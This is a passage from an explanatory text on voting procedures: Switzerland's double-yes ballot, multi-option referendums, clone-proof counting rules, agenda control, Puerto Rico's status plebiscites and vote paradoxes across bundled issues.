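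Three questions with three possible responses each, including a blank, allow 27 ways to fill in the ballot. Fourteen of these are contradictory, such as voting against the initiative and for the counter-proposal but choosing the initiative in the deciding question. The government decided to count these ballots anyway, because removing them would have complicated the count and the deciding question matters only if both texts pass.

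It also had to cover the case where the voters prefer one text and the cantons the other. It proposed adding each text's percentage of the voters to its percentage of the cantons. In its example, 900,000 voters prefer the initiative and 600,000 the counter-proposal, while the cantons prefer the counter-proposal by 14½ to 8½ (some small cantons count as half). The initiative scores 60 plus 37, or 97, and the counter-proposal scores 40 plus 63, or 103, so the counter-proposal takes effect even though most voters preferred the initiative. The government expected to need this calculation once every 20 to 40 years at most. The Swiss federal government's *Cash initiative and counter-proposal* gives the same rule for a vote in 2026.

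### Do reformers get two votes?

When the Swiss government consulted the cantons, parties and associations in 1983, several objected that reformers would now have two votes and opponents of reform only one. The Federal Council replied that opponents could vote no twice, and that each yes and each no would carry the same weight. This holds in the parking example, where the 60 reformers cast two yeses each and the other 40 voters cast two noes each. If the opponents had been in the majority, both schemes would have failed.

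Some critics also thought it illogical to accept two texts that exclude each other. The government agreed that nobody could want both equally strongly, but pointed out that a person could still prefer each to the existing law. Under Article 76 of the present statute, droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Act of 17 December 1976 on Political Rights* (1976), voters state whether they prefer each text "to the law currently applicable".

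The canton of Vaud worried that committed supporters and opponents of reform would decide the final choice between the two texts. The government replied that Vaud was wrong to assume the two reform camps would cancel each other out. In the parking example they do. Thirty people prefer A and 30 prefer B, so the status quo's supporters choose the scheme by 21 to 19. This may irritate the reformers, but the people who voted no will also have to park under the new scheme.

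### The double yes in practice

Switzerland and Liechtenstein have allowed the double yes since 1987, according to *Voting beyond vetoing*, Wagenaar's (2021) doctoral thesis on referendums with more than two options.

The Liechtenstein National Administration explains in *The "double yes"* that, under the old system, parliament could use a counter-proposal as a "very targeted means" of opposing an initiative, because the yes votes regularly split and neither text got a majority. The country's Constitutional Court considered this effect unconstitutional. This official account is strong evidence that parliament could use vote splitting to defeat initiatives, though it does not name any that parliament defeated this way.

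Liechtenstein first used the double yes in March 2003, when the ruling prince and his heir proposed an initiative to amend the constitution and citizens proposed a rival one. If both texts succeed, officials recount the ballots and assign each double yes to the text that the voter preferred. People who voted no to both have no influence on this second count. In the parking example, A and B would tie at 30 each under this method, whereas A wins by 51 to 49 under the Swiss one.

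The answers on a Swiss ballot can conflict. Wagenaar found six referendums with a deciding question, and in one of them, Switzerland's in 2010, the text with more approval lost the deciding question. The government had shown in 1984 how a similar conflict could arise. Suppose 11 per cent of voters approve only the initiative, 40 per cent approve both texts but prefer the counter-proposal, 29 per cent reject both and leave the deciding question blank, and 20 per cent hand in a blank ballot. The initiative passes by 51 to 29. The counter-proposal fails with 40 yeses and 40 noes, although it leads the deciding question by 40 to 11. The initiative becomes law because the deciding question counts only if both texts pass. With slightly more opposition to the counter-proposal, this would be a majority cycle, in which the initiative beats the status quo, the status quo beats the counter-proposal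 and the counter-proposal beats the initiative.

On 8 March 2026 the Swiss voted on an initiative called "Cash is freedom" and on a counter-proposal. Both proposed to put the supply of cash into the constitution. The polling institute gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse März 2026* (2026) reports that the counter-proposal won 73.4 per cent of the vote and every canton, while the initiative failed with 45.6 per cent. *Swiss reject "cash initiative" but support constitutional guarantee of cash supply* (Šedová 2026), a note on a law firm's website, gives the counter-proposal 62.6 per cent in the deciding question. The Canton of Bern's provisional official count, *Votation du 08 mars 2026* (2026), gives it 64.8 per cent in that canton. The deciding question did not affect the outcome because only one text had passed.

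In Bern, at least 53,619 people, or 13 per cent of voters, used the new right to approve both proposals, since the 409,933 ballots included 172,566 yeses for the initiative and 290,986 for the counter-proposal. Before 1987 they would have had to drop one yes or lose their vote. The counter-proposal was popular enough that it might have passed under the old rule too, depending on how these people used their only yes.

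### Single-choice ballots elsewhere

Wagenaar collected 106 referendums with three or more options, held between 1848 and 2019 in countries and dependent territories. In 62 per cent of them, voters chose one option and the option with the most votes came first, although around half of these referendums also required a majority for any change. In 1996, Slovenia asked separate questions about three electoral systems but let each voter approve only one.

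In 1978 the Virgin Islands voted on the death penalty. Of those voting, 41.5 per cent wanted it for all first-degree murders, 13.8 per cent wanted it under certain conditions and 44.7 per cent opposed it entirely. The islands did not introduce it, although 55.3 per cent supported it in some form. If supporters of the broader version would also have accepted the restricted one, which seems likely, the restricted version would have beaten the status quo. It came last in the vote because it was few voters' first choice.

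Andorra voted on its electoral system in 1982. Proportional representation for both local and national elections got 24 per cent, and proportional representation for local elections alone got 43.3 per cent. The existing majority system got 32.8 per cent but stayed in place because no option reached the required majority. About two-thirds of voters had supported a change to local elections. The reform failed because the vote required a majority but let each voter choose only one option. Under plurality rule, proportional representation for local elections would have won.

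A single-choice ballot also split the votes for change in the Cook Islands in 1994, but the split did not decide the result. People could choose parliamentary terms of three, four or five years. The existing five-year term came first with 41.8 per cent, but it looked more popular than it was because the other 58 per cent or so split between the two shorter terms. Change required a two-thirds majority, so the supporters of shorter terms would have fallen short even if they had all chosen the same one. In 1999 the government offered only a four-year term, which won a majority but again missed the two-thirds threshold. It passed in 2004.

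A run-off is another remedy for vote splitting. Newfoundland, then a British dominion, used one in 1948 to decide its future. In the first vote, 44.6 per cent chose self-government, which the ballot called "responsible government", 41.1 per cent chose to join Canada, and the rest chose to keep the commission that governed them. The two leading options went to a second vote, and joining Canada won with 52.3 per cent, whereas self-government would have won under plurality rule.

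A run-off would also lead to reform in the parking example, since either scheme beats the status quo by 60 to 40. But A and B tie for second place in the first round, so one extra vote for B would put B in the run-off and eliminate A, the Condorcet winner. The double yes keeps both schemes in the contest until voters have compared them.

### An experiment on speed limits

A referendum cannot show how the same electorate would have voted on a different ballot, but an experiment can come closer by randomly assigning people to different ballots. *Survey experiment multi-option ballot question structures* (Wagenaar, van der Meer and Jacobs, 2021) provides data from one such experiment. In March 2020, 3,445 people in the Netherlands answered questions about motorway speed limits, a prominent issue because the government was planning to lower the limit from 130 km/h. About half considered limits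 of 100, 120 and 130 km/h. The others considered three schemes that do not lie on a single scale, such as a lower limit in rush hour or on certain routes.

The results in Wagenaar's thesis for the three plain speed limits were as follows.

| Ballot | Support for 130 km/h | Leading option |
|---|---|---|
| Choose 120 or 130 | 32.1% | 120, with 67.9% |
| Choose 100 or 130 | 50.0% | Tie |
| Rank all three | 26.8% (first choices) | 100, with 40.0% of first choices |
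| Tick any number of the three | 21.1% | 120, with 47.9% |
| Yes or no to 100, yes or no to 120 | Not listed | 120, with 83.3% |

Support for the status quo was between 5 and 29 percentage points lower when people ranked or ticked options from a list of three than when they chose between two. Three of the four differences were statistically significant. The researchers concluded that many people vote for the status quo in ordinary referendums because they dislike the one alternative.

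That conclusion is reasonable, but the drop in support for 130 partly reflects the addition of another option. Someone whose favourite is 120 and who prefers 130 to 100 expresses that preference accurately by choosing 130 when the only other option is 100, and can switch to 120 once it is on the ballot. The drop therefore does not show that people were biased towards the status quo in the two-way vote.

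Roughly 70 per cent of the people who answered separate yes-or-no questions voted yes to a limit of 100 km/h, yet only half of those who had to choose between 100 and 130 chose 100. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions. Some people probably voted yes to a limit they could tolerate, even if they would rather have kept 130. A high yes vote on a yes-or-no ballot may therefore overstate how many people want a change.

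People seldom ticked more than one option in a list, even though they were allowed to. Those who considered the rush-hour and route schemes ticked 1.15 options on average, but approved 2.21 when asked a separate yes-or-no question about each. When the options were plain speed limits, none reached half on the tick-any-number ballot, so under a majority requirement 130 km/h would have stayed in force with 21.1 per cent support. Letting people tick several options does not prevent vote splitting if most still tick only one. Asking about each option separately seems to work better.

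Ranking also avoided the problem. The 100 km/h limit led on first choices, but 95 per cent of the people who ranked 130 first ranked 120 second. After 130 was eliminated and its votes were transferred, 120 won with 57.2 per cent. It was also the Condorcet winner, beating 100 by 54.2 per cent to 45.8 in a two-way vote.

The researchers reversed the order of the options for some people and found no statistically significant effects. But only about 150 people received each version of a ballot, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. On the tick-any-number ballot, support for 120 was 51.9 per cent in one order and 44.3 per cent in the other, so under a majority requirement it would have passed in the first and failed in the second. A larger experiment could show whether that gap was due to chance.

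People coped well with the extra questions. When the options were speed limits on a scale, over 99 per cent gave consistent answers to the yes-or-no questions and the deciding question, compared with 88 per cent for the more complicated schemes. Age, education and interest in politics did not predict who answered inconsistently. But the topic was familiar, there was no campaign, and the researchers did not study strategic voting.

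### When voters withhold their second yes

Strategic voting can defeat the double yes, although the Swiss Federal Council argued in 1984 that nobody would gain from it because the new ballot let people express any preference. In the parking example, B's supporters can gain. They can foresee that A will win the deciding question by 51 to 49. If ten of them vote no to A, it gets 50 yeses and 50 noes and fails, while B still passes by 60 to 40 and takes effect. But if ten of A's supporters also vote no to B, both schemes fail and the town keeps the status quo, which 60 people like least.

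The British House of Commons faced a similar difficulty in 2019. It had twice rejected the government's agreement for leaving the European Union, and members wanted to find out whether any alternative had a majority. On 27 March they voted yes or no to each of eight options, and all eight failed. On 1 April they voted again, this time on four options.

| Option on 1 April 2019 | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
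| A customs union with the EU | 273 | 276 |
| Membership of the single market with a customs arrangement | 261 | 282 |
| A referendum on any agreement | 280 | 292 |
| Powers for Parliament to prevent departure without an agreement | 191 | 292 |

Members could support as many options as they liked, so the ballot did not force them to split their votes. Many supported more than one, as the yes votes add up to 1,005 in a House of 650 members. But supporters of a referendum had a reason to oppose a customs union if they thought its defeat would improve a referendum's chances, and vice versa. The customs union would have passed if two members had voted yes instead of no.

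Some of the options were also compatible. Parliament could have negotiated a customs union and then held a referendum on it, but members could not vote for that combination as a single option. The votes had no deciding question or run-off that might have forced members to compare the leading options.

The Commons also lacked a clear status quo. A Swiss citizen who votes no twice is voting to keep the existing constitution. In the Commons, rejecting everything could have led to departure without an agreement, another vote on the government's plan, a long delay or no departure at all. Members who wanted opposite outcomes could therefore all vote no, each hoping the deadlock would end in their favour. Agreeing beforehand on what would happen if every option failed would have made it harder for both sides to believe that a no vote would help them.

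## Choosing which options appear on the ballot

The double yes and the ranked ballot help voters judge the options on the ballot, but do nothing for an option that was left off. Whoever chooses the options can also change the winner by adding or removing one that would have lost anyway.

### Scotland's missing option

In 2014 Scotland voted yes or no on independence from the United Kingdom. The ballot left out further devolution, under which Scotland would have stayed in the United Kingdom but run more of its own affairs. Wagenaar notes that a significant share of voters favoured this option but could not vote for it. The imaginary figures below show what such an omission can do.

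| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | Independence | Devolution | Status quo |
| 10 | Devolution | Independence | Status quo |
| 20 | Devolution | Status quo | Independence |
| 32 | Status quo | Devolution | Independence |

On the yes-or-no ballot, the status quo wins by 52 to 48. Devolution would beat the status quo by 68 to 32 and independence by 62 to 38, so it is the Condorcet winner. However, no counting method can elect it, because it is not on the ballot.

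Now suppose the ballot includes devolution but lets each person choose only one option. Independence gets 38 votes, the status quo 32 and devolution 30, so under plurality rule Scotland becomes independent. Devolution comes last but changes the winner, because it takes 20 votes from the status quo and only 10 from independence.

Letting voters rank the options does not guarantee a better result. If officials eliminate the option with the fewest first choices and transfer its votes, devolution drops out first and the status quo again wins by 52 to 48. If they instead compare the options in pairs, devolution wins. A procedural body that adds a compromise to the ballot should therefore check that its counting method can select a compromise.

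A single broad option can also combine several different ones. In Britain's 2016 referendum on membership of the European Union, "leave" could mean anything from close ties with the EU to almost none, and voters could not say which they wanted. The House of Commons was still trying to choose between them in 2019.

### How a clone can hurt or help its twin

The simplest way to rig a list is to add clones, which are options that every voter ranks next to each other. Under plurality rule, a clone takes votes from the option it copies, as the rival parking schemes took votes from each other. If 60 of 100 voters prefer plan A to plan B but split 35 to 25 between A and a copy of it, B wins with 40 votes.

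Something similar may have happened in Oregon's 1934 election for governor, the opening example in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025). Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne, then ran as an independent. The Democrat Charles Martin won with 116,677 votes, although Zimmerman's 95,519 and Dunne's 86,923 together made up about 61 per cent of the votes for the three candidates. The totals do not show how voters ranked Zimmerman and Dunne, so the two may not have been clones in the strict sense.

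Under the Borda count, which awards points by rank, adding a clone of an option helps that option. Suppose only A and B are on the ballot, and A wins by 60 points to 40. B's supporters then add B2, which every voter ranks just below B. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none, so B beats A by 140 points to 120.

| Voters | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for B2 |
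|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A, B, B2 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | B, B2, A | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | | 120 | 140 | 40 |

B wins, although 60 voters still prefer A and nobody prefers B2 to B. Adding B2 widens the gap between B and A on the 40 ballots that put A last and leaves it unchanged on the other 60. One such clone can overturn any majority smaller than two-thirds, and three can overturn any majority smaller than four-fifths.

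Someone rigging a plurality vote would therefore add a copy of the option they oppose to the ballot, whereas under a Borda count they would add a copy of the one they favour. This is especially easy when the options are drafts of a text, but it can also work when they are people. The economist Nicolaus Tideman recalls winning a school election after he nominated his opponent's best friend.

### Rules that clones cannot upset

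In 1987 Tideman proposed a test for voting rules, called independence of clones. It has two parts:

- A member of a group of clones wins if and only if some member of that group still wins after one of the clones is removed.
- An option outside the group wins if and only if it still wins after any one of the clones is removed.

According to *Cloning in Elections* (2014), only the single transferable vote passed among the well-known rules Tideman examined. It eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. Tideman then devised another method, Ranked Pairs, which passed except in some cases involving ties. He and Thomas Zavist fixed those cases in 1989.

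A hypothetical example from Berker and colleagues shows how both methods work. Twelve committee members are choosing between drafts of a set of rules, and A1 and A2 are two versions of the same draft.

| Members | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A1 | A2 | B | C |
| 2 | A2 | A1 | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A2 | A1 |
| 3 | C | A2 | A1 | B |

Under plurality rule, B wins with 4 votes. Without A2 on the ballot, A1 would win with 5.

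The single transferable vote eliminates A2 first. A2's two votes go to A1, because anyone who ranks one clone first ranks the other second. C is eliminated next, its three votes also go to A1, and A1 beats B by 8 to 4. Removing A2 beforehand would not have changed this result.

Ranked Pairs accepts two-way majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. Here B beats C by 9 to 3, A2 beats A1 by 9 to 3, and both versions of A beat B by 8 to 4. C beats both versions of A by 7 to 5, but this would complete a cycle, so the method skips it and A2 wins. A clone has the same majority as its twin for or against every outside option, so adding one only repeats comparisons already in the count.

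Schulze's method also passes the test. It uses chains of majorities leading from one option to another, and the strength of each chain is the size of its smallest majority.

However, if even one member ranked B between A1 and A2, then A1 and A2 would no longer be clones and the guarantee would not apply. Exact clones are probably rare in a large electorate.

### Which of the clones should win

The single transferable vote elected A1, although 9 of the 12 members preferred A2. Independence of clones allows this because it requires only that some version of A win.

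Berker and colleagues study a stricter test, composition consistency. A rule passes if it gives the same result when it is applied first to the groups of clones, with each group treated as a single option, and then to the options in the winning group. In the committee, A wins the first step and A2 beats A1 in the second, so A2 should win. The single transferable vote fails the test because it eliminates A2 while most of the committee members who prefer A2 to A1 still support B or C.

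Schulze's method also fails the test. In an example with 15 voters, it declares a tie between two clones although 8 voters prefer one and 7 the other. Ranked Pairs passes if one voter's ranking settles every tie, but this gives that voter more influence than the others. Berker and colleagues also show that any rule that treats all options alike can be made to pass by running it first on the groups of clones and then within the winning group.

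People also have to believe that a method is clone-proof. Major American parties still hold primaries to pick one candidate for the few elections that use the single transferable vote, although running several would not hurt the party's chances. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone with little ability to calculate can see that clones make no difference by watching the count step by step under the single transferable vote and Ranked Pairs, but not under Schulze's method. This matters for any group whose members might withdraw good proposals for fear of splitting the vote.

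Clone-proof methods do not protect against the removal of an option that has no clone. If the committee's chair leaves B off the list, C beats both versions of A by 7 to 5 and wins under the single transferable vote or Ranked Pairs. B would have lost if listed, but it would have kept C from winning. The chair can change the result this way because the committee has a majority cycle. If there is a Condorcet winner, Ranked Pairs elects it whatever else is on the ballot, so the chair would have to remove the Condorcet winner to change the result.

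### How hard it is to work out what to remove

In 1992 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick began to study how hard it is to work out which options or voters to add or remove to control an election. Later researchers use three labels, which *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting* (2012) defines. A voting rule is immune to a type of control if the chair can never succeed with it. It is vulnerable if the chair can sometimes succeed and a computer can quickly work out when. It is resistant if the chair can sometimes succeed but working out when is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case as the number of options and voters grows.

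In approval voting, people tick every option they accept and the one with the most ticks wins. A chair can make an option win by deleting the options ahead of it, but cannot stop the leading option by deleting its rivals. If A gets 60 ticks, B 50 and C 40, deleting A makes B win, but deleting B or C leaves A the winner. *Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming* (2014) lists both results. Both depend on the assumption that people tick the same options whatever else is on the list, which real voters may not do.

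Plurality rule is classed as resistant to both adding and deleting options, even though a single clone can change the result, because the label describes the hardest cases. Most real ballots are short. A chair who wants to keep one of six proposals and may delete any of the others has only 2⁵, or 32, possible ballots to check. With 20 proposals there are 524,288, which a computer can still check easily.

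Yang (2025), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, points out that election problems that are hard in theory have often been quick to solve in experiments on practical cases. The chair's main difficulty is more likely to be finding out what the voters want than doing the computation.

Yang studied two procedures that parliaments use. In amendment voting, which is common in Britain and the United States, members vote between the first two options, then between the winner and the third, and so on. In successive voting, which Germany and Denmark use, members consider one option at a time and adopt the first that a majority prefers to all the options still to come.

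Yang found that a computer can quickly calculate which options to add or delete under amendment voting, but that this is hard under successive voting. Amendment voting depends only on two-way majorities, while each decision in successive voting depends on how many members prefer one option to all the remaining ones, so the effect of one deletion depends on what else the chair deletes. Even under successive voting, the chair can calculate which deletions would make a favourite win if only a few options come after it, as will often happen in a parliament.

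Under amendment voting, if the chair's favourite comes first, adding more options can never help it win, because it has to beat every other option in turn.

### Withdrawing a proposal to change the winner

People who propose options can also change the list by withdrawing one. In the committee of 12, the four members who like B best prefer C to either version of A. Under the single transferable vote, A1 wins if they leave B on the ballot, but C wins if they withdraw it. Similarly, the senator in Pliny's letter made banishment more likely to win by withdrawing his motion for the death penalty.

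Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, proved that this problem affects almost every voting procedure. If a procedure always elects a candidate whom everyone ranks first, and does not simply follow one voter's wishes, then in some situations a candidate who cannot win can change the result by entering or leaving the race. The theorem does not show how common these situations are.

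Berker and colleagues identify an exception. Suppose each candidate would rather lose to a clone than to anyone else, and would rather lose to a member of any wider group of similar candidates it belongs to than to someone outside that group. Under a clone-proof rule, no candidate then gains by withdrawing. The committee does not meet this condition, because B has no clone and its supporters prefer C to A.

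### Issues that nobody raises

Sometimes an issue stays off the agenda even though most people would vote for it. In *Deciding on what to Decide*, Barberà and Gerber (2021) model a group that first chooses which issues to take up and then votes on them. Anyone with the power to set the agenda can add an issue, but nobody can remove one, and issues that nobody adds stay undecided.

In one example, a club with three members is considering three candidates for membership. Any member may nominate a candidate, and two votes are enough to elect one. Each member strongly dislikes one candidate, but the other two members would vote for that candidate, so everyone who is nominated gets in. The table adds up how satisfied each member would be with each outcome.

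| Candidates nominated and elected | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Candidate 1 | 6.04 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Candidates 1 and 2 | 7.14 | 7.14 | 11.3 |
| All three | 8.34 | 8.34 | 8.34 |

Member 2 would like to nominate candidate 1 and stop there. But member 1, who dislikes candidate 1, would then gain by nominating candidate 2, and members 1 and 2 would both gain by adding candidate 3. All three candidates would join the club, and every member would be less satisfied than if nobody had been nominated. The members can foresee this, so they nominate no one, even though each candidate would have won by two votes to one.

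An issue's absence from the agenda is therefore poor evidence that it lacks support. Barberà and Gerber also found that small changes in preferences can produce very different agendas. Under some procedures, the chair can keep an issue off the agenda by announcing the order in which members will vote on the alternatives. In the model, agenda setters know exactly how everyone will vote, which is more realistic for a small club than for a country.

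### Puerto Rico rejects the whole list

A ballot can name an option and still leave out what its supporters want. Puerto Rico is a United States territory with its own constitution, a status known as commonwealth. Its main parties disagree about whether it should keep a form of commonwealth, become a US state or become independent. In a 1993 vote, commonwealth won 48.6 per cent, statehood 46.3 per cent and independence 4.4 per cent, according to *Puerto Rico* (Laney 1998), a chronology written for the US Congress.

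Puerto Rico voted again on 13 December 1998. This time, the pro-statehood party had written the description of commonwealth on the ballot. According to CBS News, the description suggested that Congress could take away Puerto Ricans' US citizenship. The pro-commonwealth party objected and urged people to vote for "none of the above".

| Option in 1998 | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 787,900 | 50.3% |
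| Statehood | 728,157 | 46.5% |
| Independence | 39,838 | 2.5% |
| Free association | 4,536 | 0.3% |
| Commonwealth, as described | 993 | 0.1% |

Between 1993 and 1998, the vote for commonwealth fell from 826,326 to 993, while statehood's share hardly changed. "None of the above" won almost as many votes in 1998 as commonwealth had in 1993. The most likely explanation is that most supporters of commonwealth still wanted it but rejected the version on the ballot. One woman who chose "none of the above" told The Christian Science Monitor, "I believe in the system we have now".

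Governor Pedro Rosselló, who supported statehood, argued that it had won because almost everyone who chose an actual status had chosen statehood. It received 94.1 per cent of the votes for the four named options, and that might have been the official result if "none of the above" had not been on the ballot. Including "none of the above" let a majority reject the list, but there was no way to tell from the count what those voters wanted instead. A better safeguard would have been to let each option's supporters write its description and have a neutral body check it for accuracy.

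The dispute over how to describe commonwealth continued. Statehood came first in the plebiscites of 2012, 2017, 2020 and 2024, all held under governments of the party that favoured it. *Puerto Ricos seven status plebiscites* attributes these victories to the alternative definitions of commonwealth that the party put on the ballot. The first draft of the 2017 ballot left out the existing status. The organisers added it after the US Justice Department objected, but many supporters of an improved commonwealth boycotted the vote.

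### Who asks the question and who writes the answers

*Setting the voting agenda for multi-option referendums* (Wagenaar and Hendriks, 2021) sorts referendums with three or more options into six models by who triggers the vote and who writes the options.

| Model | Who triggers the vote | Who writes the options | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative with an official counter-proposal | Citizens, by petition | Citizens, then parliament | Switzerland 2000, solar energy |
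| Competing initiatives | Citizens, by petition | Rival groups, sometimes parliament too | Uruguay 1958, constitution |
| Citizens' alternative to a new law | Citizens, by petition | Parliament, then citizens | Canton of Bern 2011, energy |
| Rival party plans | Parliament | Political parties | Sweden 1980, nuclear power |
| Experts' list | Parliament | A commission or committee | New Zealand 1992, voting system |
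| Filtered public suggestions | Parliament | The public, then a panel | New Zealand 2015, flag |

An initiative gives citizens the most control, because they can choose the subject and write at least one of the options. In practice, this power belongs mainly to groups organised enough to collect the signatures. If parliament alone can reply, it can place its counter-proposal between the initiative and the status quo to attract the most votes. Allowing competing initiatives lets other citizens reply too.

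Citizens who write an alternative to a new law cannot choose the subject, but they can do more than veto the law. In the canton of Bern, 79 per cent of voters approved the citizens' version of an energy law and only 32 per cent approved the parliament's. However, the parliament can also submit its own alternative alongside its main proposal, and critics say it has used this right to disqualify citizens' counter-proposals.

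When parties write the options, citizens can only choose among them. Sweden's 1980 referendum offered three plans for nuclear power. Two were very similar, and none would have kept nuclear power in the long term. The similar plans got 18.9 and 39.1 per cent, and the third, which called for a faster phase-out, got 38.7 per cent. If one per cent of voters had switched from the larger of the similar plans to the smaller, the third plan would have come first, even though the similar plans had 58 per cent between them.

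Letting experts draw up the list of options can make it more balanced, but much depends on who appoints them and whether politicians accept their advice. In New Zealand, a royal commission recommended replacing the voting system with a mixed-member proportional one. The governing party did not want such a radical change and avoided a direct vote between the two systems. A parliamentary committee proposed a ballot with three alternatives and added a fourth after public submissions, but voters still chose the mixed-member system.

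Public consultation lets anyone suggest an option without collecting signatures, but a panel decides which suggestions voters see. New Zealanders submitted 10,292 designs for a new flag in 2015, and a panel shortlisted four. Many people complained that the four were too similar to each other and too close to what the prime minister wanted. After a petition with 50,000 signatures, parliament added a fifth.

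Voters ranked the five flags, and the winning design later lost to the existing flag in a second vote. Ranking made similar designs less likely to split the vote than under plurality rule. But similar designs can still take every place on a short list, and no method of counting can correct that. A right to add an option by petition is a better remedy, if the deadline comes after the draft list is public.

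### Making people choose between proposing and voting

Some theorists have tried to design procedures in which nobody gains by manipulating the list of options. Vannucci compares two ways to let members set their own agenda. If they choose the options first and rank them afterwards, preventing manipulation requires Arrow's third condition. Once a few modest requirements are added, the only rule that meets them all always declares every option equal.

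If members instead rank all the admissible options at the same time as they propose which to put on the ballot, many rules resist manipulation, although these rules sometimes lead to a stalemate. This works only if some other procedure has already decided which options are admissible.

In *Propose or Vote*, Gersbach (2025) suggests that members who make a proposal should give up their vote. If one member proposes, the group adopts that proposal. If two or more do, a random draw selects two proposals and the remaining members vote between them. If nobody proposes, the group adopts a randomly chosen member's favourite.

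Suppose five committee members want to spend 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9 million on a park, and anyone who proposes an amount gives up their vote. The Condorcet winner is 4 million, the middle member's favourite. If she is the only one to propose an amount and she proposes 4 million, no other member can get a better result by making a proposal too. For example, if the member who wants 7 million proposes that amount, the other three vote, and the two who want 1 and 2 million defeat it. Any proposal below 4 million would also lose, because the members who want 7 and 9 million would vote against it.

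With an even number of members, the procedure can favour extremes. In Gersbach's example, four members have favourites at −4, −3, 3 and 4 on a scale. If the members at −4 and 4 propose their favourites, the other two split their votes and a coin toss decides. The member at −3 might want to propose something more moderate, but he would lose his vote by doing so, leaving the member at 3 as the only voter. No member can gain by being the only one to change strategy, so the group may end up with one of the extremes.

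Gersbach's solution is to add an artificial voter with a randomly chosen favourite whenever the number of members is even, and to hold knockout votes if there are several proposals. He proves that under these rules, when the number of members is odd, the middle member makes the sole proposal in the only equilibrium. When the number is even, the artificial voter might be in the middle, and it is not allowed to propose.

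The procedure also relies on the strong assumptions that members' preferences are single-peaked along one line, as in the invented Senate, and that everyone knows how opinions are distributed. A small committee setting a budget might come close to meeting these assumptions, but Puerto Rico's voters would not. Statehood, commonwealth and independence do not have to lie on a single line, and few of the two million voters could know that they were in the middle.

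## Voting on issues separately or as packages

Separate votes gave the town a park and a library although only 35 of its 100 voters wanted both. To avoid such results, a procedural body can let people vote on combinations, or packages, instead. Two proposals make four packages (both, either one alone, or neither). Each further proposal doubles the number, so n yes-or-no proposals make 2ⁿ packages, and ten make 1,024. The packages exclude each other even when the proposals in them do not, because the group can end up with only one package.

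The body can also bundle, which means choosing one package itself and asking for a yes or no to the whole of it.

### Three purchases that nobody wants together

The textbook chapter *Trouble in Direct Democracy* describes three flatmates considering buying a grill, a football table and faster internet. They like all three ideas, but each privately believes they cannot afford everything. In the table below, YYN means yes to the grill and the football table, and no to the internet.

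| Flatmate | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | YYN | YNY | NYY | YYY |
| Mike | NYY | YNY | YYN | YYY |
| Pete | YNY | YYN | NYY | YYY |

Each voter ranks the packages with one item or none below their third choice and above their last, so all three would rather buy nothing than everything.

If they vote on each item separately and follow their first choices, the grill passes with the votes of Dave and Pete, the football table with those of Dave and Mike, and the internet with those of Mike and Pete. They buy all three, which is the outcome they all like least, so any other package would have beaten it by 3 to 0.

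This happens because their preferences are not separable. Dave wants the grill unless the other two items both pass, but he can't say so when asked about the grill alone. If his preferences were separable and YYN were his favourite, he would want the grill whatever else passed, so he would prefer YYY to NYY and could not rank YYY last. A voter with separable preferences always ranks the exact opposite of his favourite last. If all three flatmates had separable preferences and ranked YYY last, they would each like NNN best, and nothing would pass.

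Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, showed that when some preferences are non-separable, separate votes can select a Condorcet loser, an option that loses to every other in a two-way vote, or even an outcome that everyone likes less than all the alternatives. Separate votes can also fail to select a Condorcet winner, as they do here. The grill and the internet without the football table would beat each of the other two-item packages by 2 to 1 and everything else by 3 to 0.

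Of the 24 ways to rank the four outcomes of two proposals, 8 are separable. With three proposals, 96 of the 40,320 possible rankings are separable. People do not choose their rankings at random, and many proposals are unrelated except that money can link them. Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats (2011), in *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections*, modelled voters who care about the total cost of what passes, and found that their preferences were non-separable in all but the most extreme cases. A body that puts several expensive projects on one ballot should therefore expect some voters' answers to depend on each other.

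### A winning combination that nobody marked

None of the flatmates voted for all three purchases. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) studies this pattern, in which the combination that wins issue by issue is the one that the fewest people, or nobody, voted for. With four issues, the winning combination can be the opposite of the most popular one. Suppose 11 people vote as follows.

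| Voters | Votes on the four issues |
|---|---|
| 2 | YYYN |
| 2 | YYNY |
| 2 | YNYY |
| 2 | NYYY |
| 3 | NNNN |

Every issue passes by 6 to 5, although nobody voted yes to all four and the most common ballot said no to all four.

This paradox can occur without non-separable preferences, and it may do no harm. If the flatmates had plenty of money, they could have the same first choices and all rank YYY second, and their ballots would be the same as before. Separate yes-or-no questions therefore don't show whether a result is a reasonable compromise or one that everyone hates.

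In November 1990, Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions. Brams and colleagues examined about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County and found none that matched the county's result on all 28. There are about 268 million possible packages of yes and no answers to 28 propositions, and most were bound to get no votes, which makes the finding less surprising.

Three of the propositions, all on borrowing for environmental projects, are more informative. The county approved two and rejected the one between them, a combination that fewer than 6 per cent of voters chose. It was the fifth most common of the eight possible combinations, while 26 per cent of voters said yes to all three and 25 per cent said no to all three. Many people apparently saw the three as belonging together, but the ballots do not show how much they minded getting two.

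Legislatures produce similar results. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, although only 18 per cent of members voted for both. Democrats alone carried the budget. Three-quarters of Republicans and 40 per cent of Democrats supported the trade agreement. A single vote on the two together might have failed, unless enough members had accepted the measure they disliked to get the one they wanted.

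### How a bundle passes what would fail alone

Bundling can also help a group. Suppose three projects each benefit a different voter by 5 and harm the other two by 2 each.

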